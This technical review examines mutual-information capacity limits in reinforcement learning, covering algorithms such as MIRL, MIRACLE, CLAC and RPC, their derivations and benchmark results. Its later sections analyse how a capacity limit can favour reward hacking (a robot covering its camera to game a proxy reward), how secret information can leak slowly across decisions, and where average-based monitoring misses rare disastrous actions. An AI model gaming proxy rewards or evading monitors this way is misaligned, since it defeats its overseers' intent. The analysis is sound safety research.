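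Cognitive models have used target-seeking rules too. Gershman and Lai (2021), in *The Reward-Complexity Trade-off in Schizophrenia*, wanted a rule that reduces the squared gap between the policy information and C. Their agent has a learned preference θ(s,a) for each action, and its policy is proportional to ρ(a) exp(θ(s,a)/λ). After each choice, 1/λ changes by

η(C − R)[θ(s,a) − Σ π(a′|s)θ(s,a′)]

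where R is the latest value of log π(a|s) − log ρ(a).

This rule does not steer towards C on average. The term in square brackets compares the chosen action's preference with the average preference, so it averages to zero over the agent's own choices. If R comes from the previous trial, the average change in 1/λ is zero. If R comes from the current trial, the average change is −η/λ times the variance of the preferences, so 1/λ drifts downwards whatever the value of C. The simpler rule in *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression* avoids this problem. It changes 1/λ by η(C − ξ), where ξ is a running average of log π(a|s) − log ρ(a).

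Haarnoja and colleagues note that this kind of method is guaranteed to converge only under convexity, which neural networks lack, but they found that the method works in practice. In the earlier example with best returns of 0, 4 and 10 at 0, 1 and 2 bits, no λ selects the 1-bit policy. If the target were 1 bit, λ would stay near 5 per bit while the agent switched between 0 and 2 bits.

The target also applies to an estimate of the mutual information. In the steering example, CLAC would measure 3.3 bits when the true figure is 1, so a target of 2 bits would force the car to steer less precisely even though it was already within the limit. The batch usually comes from the replay buffer, as in the version of the entropy update in the 2024 survey *Reinforcement Learning*. The limit then applies to the buffer's mix of states, which may differ from the states the agent now visits.

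### What MI-SARSA converges to

MI-SARSA builds on SARSA, a method that learns the value of each action from the reward that follows and the value of the next action the agent takes. Wu and Sims subtract the information penalty from each reward and leave the rest of the method unchanged. The agent chooses actions by softmax, with probabilities proportional to exp(Q(s,a)/τ), where the temperature τ is set separately from λ.

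In soft actor-critic, Q(s,a) leaves out the penalty for the current action, which enters later through the policy. In MI-SARSA, the penalty is already inside Q. Let Q₀(s,a) be the reward plus the discounted value of what follows, before the current step's penalty. Once learning has settled,

Q(s,a) = Q₀(s,a) − λ log π(a|s) + λ log ρ(a)

The softmax rule also requires τ log π(a|s) to equal Q(s,a) plus a constant that is the same for every action. Substituting for Q and collecting the log π terms gives

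(τ + λ) log π(a|s) = Q₀(s,a) + λ log ρ(a) + constant

and therefore

π(a|s) ∝ ρ(a)^(λ/(τ+λ)) exp(Q₀(s,a)/(τ+λ))

The best policy under the penalty is proportional to ρ(a) exp(Q₀(s,a)/λ). MI-SARSA's policy gives less weight to both the default ρ(a) and the action values. At τ = λ, the default enters as its square root, so default odds of 16 to 1 count as only 4 to 1. For given action values, MI-SARSA's policy maximises value minus λ times the KL penalty, plus τ times the entropy, so the softmax rule in effect adds a maximum-entropy bonus.

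The table shows the settled policy in the task with a 90% state and a 10% state, at λ = 1/3:

| τ | Default probability of A | Right in state 1 | Right in state 2 | Reward | I(S;A), bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approaching 0 | 0.942 | 99.7% | 55.3% | 0.953 | 0.194 |
| 0.1 | 0.930 | 98.7% | 57.9% | 0.946 | 0.175 |
| 1/3 | 0.862 | 91.8% | 64.2% | 0.890 | 0.117 |

At τ = 1/3, the agent earns less than the 0.900 it could get by always picking A, which requires no information. The best policy using 0.117 bits would earn about 0.934.

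The extra randomness remains even when the best action is the same in every state. Suppose one of two actions is always worth 1 more than the other. A capacity-limited agent should always take it, since doing so requires no information about the state. With τ = 1, MI-SARSA takes it 73% of the time at any λ. MI-SARSA's curve of reward against λ therefore also depends on τ and can lie below the true reward-complexity frontier. Keeping the current penalty out of Q and drawing actions in proportion to ρ(a) exp(Q(s,a)/λ) would remove the discrepancy.

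### When rare actions disappear

A learned default can stop the agent from exploring. If an action seems poor early in training, the policy takes it less often, which lowers the action's default probability and makes the policy take it even less often. Dropping an action completely can be right in the exact solution for a single decision, where the agent already knows what every action is worth. But a learning agent can drop an action before finding the one state where it is essential.

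Grau-Moya and colleagues point out this risk for MIRL, giving the example of an action that is useful only once and brings a strong negative reward at most other times. MIRL is especially exposed because it explores by drawing actions from the default. Suppose there are four actions, the agent explores on 5% of steps, and the default probability of the crucial action has dropped to 0.001. Exploration then leads the agent to try that action about once in 20,000 steps, and few of those attempts will be in the right state. With uniform exploration, it would try the action about once in 80 steps.

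They suggest mixing a uniform distribution into the exploration policy but do not test it. If the agent explores by drawing from the uniform distribution 10% of the time and from the default otherwise, it tries the action about once in 770 steps.

The agent may find the action and still not keep using it. An action with a default probability of 0.001 has a penalty of up to 6.9 nats, so at λ = 1 it may have to be worth almost 7 more than a common alternative before the agent prefers it. In MIRL's grid worlds, this barrier shrinks as λ falls. In an algorithm with a fixed λ, it remains, and the agent can get stuck in the kind of habit described earlier.

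A stronger remedy is to mix the uniform distribution into the default itself, which also changes the penalty. With a 10% uniform share and four actions, every action has a default probability of at least 0.025, so the penalty for taking one is at most 3.7 nats before multiplying by λ. The average penalty can then exceed λ times the policy information, but if the rest of the default is accurate, the excess is at most λ log(1/0.9), or about 0.11λ nats per step.

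## What the limit does to return, robustness and transfer

A limit on policy information rules out some policies and adds none, so it cannot raise the best return possible on a given task. When a capacity-limited agent outscores an unlimited one, the limit must have helped it learn. Researchers also hope the limit makes agents more robust, so that they lose less return when their sensors, bodies or surroundings change.

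Most of the tests with deep neural networks date from 2019 to 2023, so they are old for this field. The studies from 2026 use small grid worlds.

### Return on Atari games

In 2019, Grau-Moya and colleagues trained MIRL on 19 Atari games for 50 million steps each. They compared it with soft Q-learning, which has a uniform default, and with a deep Q-network (DQN), which has no penalty. They saved a copy of each agent every 100,000 steps, tested each copy over 30 episodes and reported the best copy's score for each game. On their scale, 0 matches random play and 100 matches a human player.

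| | DQN | Soft Q-learning | MIRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score over 19 games | 356 | 389 | 413 |
| Mean without Boxing | 255 | 284 | 306 |
| Median score | 167 | 231 | 330 |
| Games with the best score | 3 | 5 | 11 |

All three algorithms score above 2,000 in Boxing, which inflates their means, but MIRL still leads when Boxing is excluded. Its lead is less secure when the games are compared one by one. MIRL beats soft Q-learning in 12 games and loses in 7, and a split at least that uneven would happen 36% of the time if the two were equally good. MIRL also loses to DQN in Alien, 40 to 102.

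Choosing the best of about 500 copies favours algorithms with erratic scores, and Grau-Moya and colleagues call the measure "not very robust". Their learning curves avoid this problem. After 50 million steps, MIRL's median score was about 30% higher than soft Q-learning's and 50% higher than DQN's. MIRL reached soft Q-learning's final level in about half the steps.

On eight of the games, the group also tested soft Q-learning with MIRL's exploration method, which draws random actions from the learned default. This helped slightly, but soft Q-learning still trailed MIRL, so most of the gain seems to come from using the default in the action values. In grid worlds, MIRL learned faster than its rivals in a long corridor where the agent should nearly always go right, but did only about as well as they did in a grid where the agent has to go left exactly once.

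These scores are evidence that learning a default can speed up training, but none of them shows what an agent can earn under a limit, because MIRL's penalty usually weakens during training and the agent mostly takes its most probable action. The baselines were also modest for 2019. Grau-Moya and colleagues name Rainbow, a stronger descendant of DQN, as the state of the art at the time, but leave combining it with MIRL to future work.

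### Return on simulated robots

Leibfried and Grau-Moya tested MIRACLE in 2019 on eight tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, ranging from a simple pendulum to a walking humanoid. They used ten training runs that differed only in their random seeds. Their version of soft actor-critic differed from MIRACLE only in having a uniform default.

MIRACLE consistently achieved higher returns than soft actor-critic on the simpler tasks. On the harder ones, the gain was clearest in Ant, a four-legged walker. Leibfried and Grau-Moya caution that MIRACLE "may not always help", because it pulls the policy towards past actions.

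In one of the ten Ant runs, the reward started to fall sharply after 800,000 to 900,000 steps, while the other nine runs kept improving. The appendix also compares the algorithms by the highest average reward each had reached so far in training. MIRACLE clearly beats soft actor-critic by that measure in five of the eight tasks, but the measure can never go down, so it doesn't show this kind of collapse.

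Both algorithms used the same penalty weight on every task, and soft actor-critic might have done better with a weight tuned to each task. Some of the gap may also come from the constant that soft actor-critic leaves out of its penalty.

### Small changes to the task

Malloy and colleagues were more interested in generalisation. In 2020, they tested CLAC on a chain of five states. In each state, the agent picks a number between 0 and 1, and the closer it comes to that state's hidden target, the more likely it is to move on. The agent receives a reward of −1 for every step until it reaches the end. They drew new targets every 50,000 steps. They trained 48 agents with each of three algorithms: CLAC, soft actor-critic, and an imitation of MIRL that they made by adding random exploration to CLAC and shrinking λ over time.

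Just after the targets changed, the CLAC agents earned less reward than before, but they recovered quickly and overtook the others. The limit therefore helped the agents relearn faster but did not prevent the initial drop.

The chain task suits an agent that learns a default action unusually well. The targets come from a bell-shaped distribution with a mean of 0.29 and a standard deviation of 0.075, so an agent that always picks 0.29 is usually close. Malloy and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the task to highlight the difference between the algorithms. If the targets were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the agent's average action would be a much poorer guide to new targets.

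The group then trained agents on a simulated ant and a double pendulum, and tested them with altered friction, mass, force and gravity. One test changed these values by up to 5%, and a harder one by 5% to 10%. CLAC agents kept their high return in both tests, while returns for soft actor-critic and the imitation of MIRL fell a lot. The difference was clearer for the ant.

The researchers chose each penalty weight for its return under normal physics, not for its robustness, which made the comparison fairer. But they trained each algorithm only 8 times on the ant and 20 times on the pendulum. With so few ant runs, one bad run can noticeably shift the average, as happened when a MIRACLE run collapsed.

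The changes were also small compared with what a real robot might face, such as carrying a heavy load. Their exact size is unclear. The appendix lists the range for the ant's applied force as 16% either side of its midpoint in the easier test and 24% in the harder one.

### Sequences of environments

Wu and Sims ran a larger test with much simpler agents in September 2026. They trained MI-SARSA on sequences of 20 related grid worlds, for 100 episodes per world. One sequence used frozen lakes with holes in different places. The other used paths along a cliff, with three monsters in different positions. They tried 51 penalty weights from 0 to 5, with 50 seeds for each.

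Robustness here is the average return over the first 20 episodes in a new world minus the average over the last 20 in the old one. With a weak penalty, return dropped sharply at each switch. The drop shrank as the penalty weight λ increased, and at large λ return sometimes rose at the switch instead. But the return at the end of each 100-episode block fell steadily as λ increased, in both kinds of world.

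The drop under a weak penalty occurs because the agent's state is only its position, so it cannot tell that the map has changed. A strong preference for moving right from some cell, learned on the old map, may now take it into a hole. An agent with a weaker preference makes that mistake less often.

A smaller drop can also mean that the agent had less to lose. Suppose two agents have these average returns:

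| Agent | End of old map | Start of new map | Change | End of new map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak penalty | −4 | −15 | −11 | −4 |
| Strong penalty | −25 | −25 | 0 | −25 |

The agent with the strong penalty has no drop, but it does worse on the new map from the first episode to the last. An agent that never learned anything would also have no drop if the maps were equally difficult.

A positive change is equally ambiguous. Wu and Sims point out that strongly penalised agents learn slowly and may still be improving when the map changes. These agents can then do better at the start of the new block than at the end of the old one just because they have had more practice.

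A better test of transfer would compare the agent's early return on a new map with that of an agent that starts untrained. If earlier training helps, the experienced agent should start with a higher return or learn faster. Comparing early returns across penalty weights would also show whether the smaller drop makes up for the lower starting point. Wu and Sims focus on the drop and the final return, so their results show a trade-off between the two but do not establish that the penalty improves transfer.

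Some of the lost return may also come from the extra randomness of MI-SARSA's softmax rule and not from the information penalty.

### Games with other learners

When several agents learn at once, each one's environment keeps changing because the others change their behaviour. In their 2020 multi-agent study, Malloy and colleagues added an information penalty to MADDPG, a standard algorithm for this setting, and trained it on four games with five seeds each.

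In two cooperative games, a penalty weight of 0.001 gave higher or steadier reward than the standard algorithm. In one of them, an agent has to tell its partner which of three places to go to. In a competitive game, where one agent tries to push another away from its target, penalised agents did better in either role. In a game that mixes cooperation and competition, where two agents try to mislead an opponent about their target, the penalty brought no improvement, and a large enough weight made results worse.

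These results are weak evidence about policy information, because the penalty does not really measure it. MADDPG's policies are deterministic, and the mutual information of a deterministic policy equals the entropy of the agent's actions, which is 2 bits for the policy that always picks the correct action in the four-state task. Malloy and colleagues incorrectly write that it is always zero.

Their substitute uses two bell curves. One tracks the agent's recent actions, and the other fits the batch of stored actions currently used for training. The estimate is the first curve's entropy minus the second's. Neither curve depends on the state, so an agent that responds to every detail of its situation can have the same estimate as one that acts at random.

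The printed algorithm also computes a single number for each batch and subtracts it from every reward in that batch, so the penalty does not favour one action over another. The gains may therefore come from a side effect of changing the rewards, or from chance, which is hard to rule out with five seeds.

### Separate penalties on perceiving and acting

A limit on I(S;A) treats everything between the state and the action as one channel. *Disentangling representation and policy complexity in reinforcement learning* (2026), a master's thesis from Rensselaer, splits this channel in two. An encoder turns the state into one of a limited set of codes Z, and the policy chooses an action based on the code. The thesis separately penalises I(S;Z), the information the encoder passes on, and I(Z;A), the information the policy uses.

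The thesis starts with a single penalty on I(S;A) in two grid worlds, an open room and a corridor divided into zones. Reward stayed high for weights up to 1.0 and fell at 5.0, but the estimated mutual information barely changed at the moderate weights. This suggests that the agents kept their reward because they kept using about as much information as before, so the result does not show that they could earn the same reward with less.

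The thesis tests nine weights for each of two penalties, or 81 combinations per grid world. Performance fell mainly when either weight was 1.0 or more. The encoder learned useful codes even with no penalty, so the agents did not need a limit to form a workable summary of their state in these tasks.

The two penalties also affected each other. A strong encoder penalty could reduce the policy's information by destroying the signal the policy relied on. Information theory predicts this, because an action can reveal no more about the state than the code does:

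I(S;A) ≤ I(S;Z) and I(S;A) ≤ I(Z;A)

If the encoder sorts 64 cells into four groups, the action can carry at most 2 bits about the cell. But limiting the policy does not limit the encoder, which can still pass on 6 bits when the policy uses only one. In some runs, a strong policy penalty even raised the encoder's information. A policy penalty alone therefore cannot ensure that an agent takes in little about its surroundings. Changing the weight of one penalty can change the information in both the encoder and the policy, although the thesis describes the two penalties as giving independent control.

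### Robust Predictable Control

Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *Robust Predictable Control*, limited something different, the information an agent reads from its whole sequence of observations. Their method, RPC, also has an encoder that turns each observation s into a code z, but it adds a model that predicts the next code from the current code and action. The penalty at each step is

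λ(log φ(z′|s′) − log m(z′|z,a))

where φ(z′|s′) is the probability the encoder gives to the new code after seeing the new observation, and m(z′|z,a) is the probability the model gave to it in advance. If the prediction was accurate, the two terms nearly cancel. On average this is a KL penalty, with a learned default that depends on the agent's previous code and action.

An agent can reduce this penalty by learning to predict better or by staying in situations where little unexpected happens. A limit on I(S;A) does not reward predictability in the same way. A robot that alternates its left and right legs carries 1 bit of policy information per step, because its state determines which leg moves next. Under RPC the same gait can incur almost no penalty, since each code is predictable from the last.

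The difference was clear in two simulated driving tasks. On a road with oncoming traffic, agents with tight limits overtook fewer cars. When overtaking was impossible, they left a longer gap to the car in front. Agents used more bits when another car was within 15 metres, and a tightly limited agent could avoid that situation by staying more than 30 metres back. Here the limit made driving look safer, because close manoeuvres need a lot of up-to-date information about other cars.

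RPC also used its bits efficiently. On a walking task with a limit of 0.3 bits per observation, it earned a return of 3,562. At the same limit, an agent with a recurrent memory but without RPC's model earned 1,978, and agents that compressed each observation separately earned about 530. Eysenbach and colleagues say that policies using few bits will still often earn less on the training task than unlimited ones.

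In the robustness tests, the group removed observations at random, and RPC filled the gaps with its own predictions. It kept a higher return than the alternatives when many observations were missing. For Ant, the group also tried heavier bodies, more slippery surfaces and disturbances chosen to do as much damage as possible. Agents with tight limits coped better with all three. The worst disturbances flipped over ants that used 3 or more bits, but not those that used fewer.

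Most of these physics changes were tested on a single robot, and the tests do not show why the compressed agents were more robust. The agents may have been less sensitive to misleading details, or they may have learned a more cautious gait that would withstand a shove regardless of how much information the policy used.

Eysenbach and colleagues also tested transfer. They trained RPC to push an object to various positions, then reused its codes as ready-made behaviours for new tasks. The agent using these codes learned faster at first than an agent trained from scratch, though the latter eventually did better. This faster early learning is direct evidence of transfer, unlike a smaller drop in return.

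The paper also proves that an agent using at most C nats over an episode loses at most R_max√(C/2) in return if all its observations are removed, where R_max is the highest possible return. With C = 0.02, the loss is at most 10% of R_max. Once C reaches 2 nats, the bound is at least R_max and rules nothing out. At 0.3 bits per observation and a discount factor of 0.99, the discounted total is about 21 nats, so the guarantee doesn't usefully limit the loss for agents like those in the experiments.

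### Tests by other groups

In *Maximum Total Correlation Reinforcement Learning* (2025), You, Liu and colleagues retested RPC on eight tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated robots, with 20 seeds. They used both the original code and their own version, built on the same software as their soft actor-critic baseline. The table gives average scores with 90% confidence intervals.

| Task | Soft actor-critic | RPC, new version | RPC, original code |
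|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot Swingup | 154 ± 29 | 132 ± 31 | 20 ± 3 |
| Hopper Stand | 683 ± 114 | 568 ± 96 | 476 ± 101 |
| Finger Spin | 955 ± 18 | 869 ± 19 | 921 ± 13 |
| Walker Walk | 962 ± 7 | 940 ± 21 | 951 ± 2 |
| Cheetah Run | 811 ± 36 | 772 ± 57 | 636 ± 10 |
| Quadruped Walk | 738 ± 93 | 842 ± 77 | 598 ± 108 |
| Walker Run | 767 ± 13 | 778 ± 25 | 604 ± 29 |
| Walker Stand | 985 ± 2 | 980 ± 5 | 971 ± 1 |

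The original code scores below soft actor-critic on all eight tasks. The new version scores below it on six, but the intervals overlap on every task except Finger Spin. Much of the original code's deficit may therefore come from the underlying software rather than the limit. Either way, RPC does not reliably improve return on the training task, which agrees with what Eysenbach and colleagues said.

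The method proposed by You et al. rewards an agent for making its whole sequence of codes and actions predictable. Averaged over the tasks, it did better than both RPC and soft actor-critic under noisy observations, noisy actions and small changes to body mass.

In an independent test, *Reinforcement Learning with Simple Sequence Priors* (Saanum, Éltető and colleagues, 2023) compared MIRACLE with soft actor-critic on eight DeepMind Control tasks with five seeds. MIRACLE earned less reward overall, the opposite of the original finding in MuJoCo. However, the tasks were different, and this version of MIRACLE used a single Gaussian as its default action distribution instead of the original's neural network.

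The study also introduced two agents that prefer compressible sequences of actions. One learns to predict its next action from earlier ones, and the other, LZ-SAC, uses an ordinary file-compression algorithm. Saanum and colleagues compared the agents by their return per bit of policy information. The agent that learns to predict its actions came first in five tasks and LZ-SAC in three. MIRACLE, which penalises policy information directly, came first in none. One possible reason is that the main test used each agent's average action, without the randomness present in training when the penalty applied.

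They then added noise to the observations in seven of the tasks. MIRACLE lost a smaller percentage of its return than soft actor-critic did, but its return was lower to begin with, and under the heaviest noise the two earned about the same. An agent whose return falls from 800 to 240 loses 70%, and one whose return falls from 400 to 240 loses 40%, but the two are equally useful in the noisy environment. Wu and Sims's measure of the drop after a switch has the same problem.

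LZ-SAC shows how easily such rankings can change. Saanum et al. found that it matched or beat soft actor-critic on every task. You et al. tested it with 20 seeds on eight tasks, five of which Saanum et al. had also used, and its average score was lower than soft actor-critic's on all eight.

That tight limits reduce return is the most widely supported finding, observed by several groups with different algorithms. Saanum and colleagues' noise test gives partial outside support for robustness, but only in percentage terms. MIRL's Atari scores, CLAC's tolerance of altered physics and the multi-agent gains appear to have been reported only by the groups that introduced those algorithms. Both 2026 grid-world studies come from Rensselaer, where Sims's group also developed CLAC.

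## What the limit bounds and what it leaves free

A capacity limit bounds how much an agent can gain by seeing its state, but not how much it can gain by choosing a good overall mix of actions, since that requires no information about the state. This matters when the agent is trained on a proxy reward, which may differ from what its designers want, because some ways of earning proxy reward work in every state.

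### How much reward the information can add

In a single decision with rewards between 0 and 1, an agent that follows its policy produces state-action pairs with probability P(s)π(a|s). If the agent took each action just as often overall but chose it without looking at the state, the pairs would have probability P(s)P(a), where P(a) is the marginal action distribution. The policy information, I(S;A), is the KL divergence of the first distribution from the second.

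Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, says that if two distributions have a KL divergence of D nats, the average of any quantity between 0 and 1 differs between them by at most √(D/2). Applied to the reward, this gives

E[r with the policy] − E[r with actions drawn from P(a)] ≤ √(I(S;A)/2)

Three examples from the tasks above show how tight the bound is:

| Task | I(S;A), nats | Reward with the policy | Reward drawing from P(a) | Gain | Bound |
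|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two states (90% and 10%), λ = 1/3 | 0.134 | 0.953 | 0.854 | 0.099 | 0.259 |
| Four equally likely states, right 81% of the time | 0.693 | 0.811 | 0.250 | 0.561 | 0.589 |
| Two equally likely states, right 60% of the time | 0.020 | 0.600 | 0.500 | 0.100 | 0.100 |

The bound is loose in the first task and nearly exact in the other two. It also holds when the baseline is the best policy that ignores the state, because that policy earns at least as much as random draws from P(a). In the first task that policy is "always A", and seeing the state adds only 0.053 to its reward.

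If rewards span a range R instead of 1, the bound is R times as large and has the same form as Eysenbach and colleagues' guarantee about missing observations. A limit of 0.02 nats still allows a gain of a tenth of the range, and a limit of 2 nats allows a gain as large as the full range.

### Feedback control and entropy

An older theorem from physics gives a similar bound for entropy. Touchette and Lloyd (2004), in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, compare a controller that measures a system before acting on it (closed-loop control) with one that acts without measuring (open-loop control). Both try to reduce the system's entropy, which makes its final state more predictable. In this report's notation, where S is the system's initial state and A the controller's action, the theorem is

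entropy removed with feedback ≤ most entropy removable without feedback + I(S;A)

Each bit of information therefore lets the controller remove at most one extra bit of entropy. In Touchette and Lloyd's main example, the system is a single binary digit, and the controller can leave it alone or flip it. If the digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, a controller that cannot observe it cannot make it more predictable. A controller that observes it can flip every 1 and leave every 0, which uses 1 bit of information and removes 1 bit of entropy. If its sensor is wrong 10% of the time, it obtains 0.53 bits of information and removes 0.53 bits of entropy.

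The proof treats each action separately. Given action a, the initial states have distribution P(s|a). The controller does the same thing in all of them, so it acts without feedback and cannot remove more entropy than the best open-loop controller could. Averaging over actions gives H(S′|A) ≥ H(S|A) − (the open-loop maximum), where S′ is the final state. Since H(S′) is at least as large as H(S′|A), rearranging gives the theorem.

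The open-loop maximum has to cover every possible starting distribution, because P(s|a) could be any of them. This prevents the theorem from carrying over usefully to reward. If an agent without feedback may start in the most favourable state, the best reward it can earn is the best reward available. In the two-state task, an agent that is certain to start in state 1 earns 1 by always taking A. The reward version would therefore cap every policy's reward at 1 + I(S;A), which is uninformative because no policy can earn more than 1.

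Low entropy is also a poor measure of success. A controller that always crashes a car into the same wall makes the car's final position as predictable as one that always parks it in the same space.

The theorem does identify tasks that an agent with too little information cannot do. An earlier paper by Touchette and Lloyd, *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, applies it to the logistic map, a simple equation that is chaotic at many settings, meaning that nearby starting points quickly move apart. The controller can only adjust the setting slightly, and every setting it can reach is chaotic. To hold the system near a target, the controller needs at least as many bits of information per step as the least chaotic of these settings adds to the system's uncertainty.

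Suppose uncertainty grows by 0.5 bits per step, so that a small range of possible values becomes 41% wider each time. If the agent is limited to 0.3 bits per step, its uncertainty will still grow by at least 0.2 bits per step, or at least 16-fold over 20 steps. This restriction depends on the available actions. An agent that could switch on a brake to damp the system could stabilise it without any information about its state.

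### Harmful habits cost nothing

Suppose some action earns a high proxy reward in every state. An agent that always takes it has a policy information of 0 bits, so it satisfies any capacity limit. Against a fixed default that gives the action a probability of 0.001, the same behaviour incurs a penalty of log 1,000, or 6.9 nats, at every step. By the decomposition identity, the average KL divergence from a default ρ is I(S;A) + D(P(a)‖ρ). The first term is zero here, so the whole penalty comes from the second. A learned default removes that term by matching the marginal action distribution P(a).

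An agent that learns its default gradually incurs a penalty at first. Suppose the default is a running average with η = 0.01 and the action starts with a default probability of 0.001. If the agent takes the action at every step, the penalty per step falls below 0.01 nats within 500 steps. The total levels off at about 160 nats, however long the agent continues. With the fixed default, 10,000 steps would incur 69,000 nats.

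A capacity limit can lead an agent to exploit its reward when it otherwise would not. Suppose in each round, one of four rooms is dirty, and a robot can clean one room or cover its own camera. Its proxy reward depends on the camera image. Cleaning the dirty room earns 1 and cleaning any other room earns 0. Covering the camera always earns 0.9, because no dirt is visible but the robot loses a little time.

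With no penalty, the robot cleans the right room every time. This takes 2 bits, or 1.39 nats, because its action has to depend on where the dirt is. Its score after the penalty is therefore 1 − 1.39λ. When λ is above 0.072, this is less than the 0.9 it can get by always covering the camera. With a hard limit of 1 bit, the best policy covers the camera in half the rounds and cleans the right room in the rest, averaging about 0.95. If the robot could only clean, it would average 0.81 with the same limit.

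The limit has this effect because the useful behaviour depends on the state and the exploit does not. If the exploit needed more information than the useful behaviour, the limit would discourage the exploit instead. For example, an agent that had to tell each user a different lie might need more information than one that gave everyone the same honest answer. But a designer cannot assume that exploits will need more information than the useful behaviour.

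### Penalising the overall mix of actions

One remedy is to penalise the distance between the marginal and a fixed distribution ρ(a) as well, with its own weight μ:

E[r] − λ I(S;A) − μ D(P(a)‖ρ)

When μ = 0, this is the capacity-limited objective. When μ = λ, the two penalties add up to the ordinary KL penalty towards a fixed default. Values in between let a designer charge less for favouring some actions overall than for responding to the state. For a single decision, setting the derivative to zero gives the best policy:

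π(a|s) ∝ P(a)^(1−μ/λ) ρ(a)^(μ/λ) exp(r(s,a)/λ)

The effective default is now a compromise between the agent's habits and the designer's choice. If μ is half of λ and the agent always takes an action that has a probability of 0.001 under ρ, that action's effective default weight is √0.001, or about 0.03. Any positive μ also stops useful actions from disappearing completely, as long as ρ gives them some probability.

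For the cleaning robot, let ρ give covering the camera a probability of 0.001 and split the rest equally between the rooms. The results at λ = 0.1 are as follows:

| Penalty | Rounds in which the robot covers its camera |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| 0.1 × I(S;A) | 100% |
| 0.1 × I(S;A) + 0.01 × D(P(a)‖ρ) | 4.5% |
| 0.1 × I(S;A) + 0.1 × D(P(a)‖ρ) | 0.15% |

A small extra penalty is enough here because covering the camera is only slightly better than cleaning once the information penalty is included. It works less well when covering earns more. If covering earned a reward of 1.1, the robot would do it in every round without a penalty. With the fixed default, it would do it in 1.1% of rounds at λ = 0.1, but in 99% at λ = 0.01.

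The remedy also requires a designer to know in advance how often each action should occur. It uses only the overall frequency of each action, so it cannot detect a common action taken in the wrong state. Suppose ρ specifies that a payment system should approve 30% of requests. An agent that approves 30% at random incurs neither penalty, even though it ignores whether each request is legitimate. A reference policy that depends on the state could be used to detect this error.

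### The penalty as an adversary

There is a more hopeful argument, which says that a KL penalty protects an agent against errors in its reward. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, show that maximising reward minus a KL penalty is equivalent to planning against an imaginary opponent who may alter the reward within limits. Let Δ(s,a) be the amount that the opponent subtracts from the reward. In every state, the changes have to satisfy

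Σ ρ(a) exp(Δ(s,a)/λ) ≤ 1

For any change within this limit, the policy earns at least its original reward minus the KL penalty. This follows from the earlier result for a single decision, with Δ in place of the reward. No policy can make Σ π(a|s)Δ(s,a) − λ D(π(·|s)‖ρ) larger than λ log Σ ρ(a) exp(Δ(s,a)/λ). The limit on the opponent makes that bound at most zero, so the average reward lost is at most λ times the KL divergence.

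The most damaging change is

Δ(s,a) = λ log [π(a|s)/ρ(a)]

which is the penalty itself. It lowers the reward for actions that the policy takes more often than the default does, and raises it for the others. One of Brekelmans and colleagues' examples has two actions worth 1.1 and 0.8. With a uniform default and λ = 1, the best policy takes the better action 57% of the time. The worst change lowers that action's reward by 0.14 and raises the other's by 0.16, which leaves both worth 0.96. In their grid world, the worst change next to the goal makes stepping onto the goal less attractive and stepping towards the water more attractive.

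If the opponent lowers the reward for one action, it has to raise the reward for another in the same state. The theorem's guarantee therefore does not cover a proxy that overrates one action and rates the others correctly, though a particular policy may still withstand that error.

The guarantee is also relative to the penalised score, so it depends on the exact form of the penalty. An entropy bonus and a KL penalty with a uniform default differ by a constant, and that constant affects the guarantee. Brekelmans and colleagues point out that the worst changes under an entropy bonus never lower the reward, so the policy appears to be robust only to reward increases. They prefer the KL form for this reason.

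All of this assumes that the default is fixed in advance. If the default is learned, the agent chooses ρ along with its policy, and so also chooses which changes it has to withstand. For a policy that always takes the same action, the learned default gives that action a probability of 1, and the condition on the opponent becomes Δ ≤ 0 for that action. The opponent then cannot lower the action's reward, so the policy gets no protection against such reductions.

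A policy with a learned default is protected against an average loss of λ·I(S;A). In the two-state task at λ = 1/3, this average is 0.045, but the loss is spread very unevenly. The worst change lowers the reward for B in the rare state, where the agent departs from its habit, by 0.75. It lowers the reward for A in the common state by only 0.02, so the agent has the least protection for the action it takes most often.

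A fixed default of 0.001 does better, because the agent will adopt the constant action only if it is still the best option after 6.9λ is subtracted from its reward. That penalty may still be far too small. If covering the camera has a proxy reward of 0.9 but a true value of −100, λ would have to be at least 14.6 to bring the penalised score down to the true value. With proxy rewards between 0 and 1, the reward could then change the odds of one action over another by at most 7%, so the robot would also hardly respond to dirt.

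### Long tasks and rare decisions

A limit per decision becomes weaker as decisions accumulate. For a task of T steps, compare the agent with one that draws every action from the same marginal and ignores the state. The KL divergence between their trajectories is T·I(S;A), by the same cancellation as in the inference derivation. If the total return lies between 0 and R, then by Pinsker's inequality

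gain from seeing the state ≤ R√(T·I(S;A)/2)

At 0.01 nats per step, the bound reaches R after 200 steps and says nothing about longer tasks.

A limit per decision also doesn't cap the total information an agent could pass on. If an agent can see a secret 128-bit key and its limit is 0.1 bits per decision, it needs at least 1,280 decisions to reveal the whole key, or about 21 minutes at one decision per second. A limit on the total for the task would prevent this, but a longer task would then leave less information for each useful decision.

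Important decisions do not always need much information either. A choice between two actions carries at most 1 bit, whether it sets the colour of a button or launches a missile. If the choice matters only in rare states, the average is much lower. Suppose a dam controller opens an emergency gate in one state out of 1,000 and keeps it shut in the rest. Its policy information is 0.011 bits per decision. If opening the gate in that state is worth 1,000,000 and nothing else earns anything, seeing the state adds about 999 per decision on average, well within the bound of 63,000.

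An agent that behaved well in 999 states and did something disastrous in the remaining one would have the same low average. A penalty can prevent this only if λ is large relative to the reward at stake. The log-ratio for opening the gate is 6.9 nats, so with a learned default the agent leaves the gate closed only when λ is at least roughly a seventh of the reward. About the same λ would also stop the dam controller from opening the gate in an emergency.

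Monitoring the KL divergence in each state would be more informative than monitoring the average, because the divergence would jump to 6.9 nats in the rare state. Per-state monitoring would still miss a case where the usual action is disastrous, such as keeping the gate shut during a flood.

### Computation and knowledge of the environment

Policy information measures how much an action reveals about the state, which can be very little even when choosing the action took a lot of computation. Suppose an agent sees a 100-digit number and presses one of two buttons. It could choose by whether the last digit is even, which is easy to check, or by whether the number of prime factors is even, which may take an enormous calculation. In both cases, each press reveals about 1 bit about the number. Similarly, in a chess position with 30 legal moves, a move carries at most 4.9 bits, whether the player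 picks it at a glance or after searching a billion positions.

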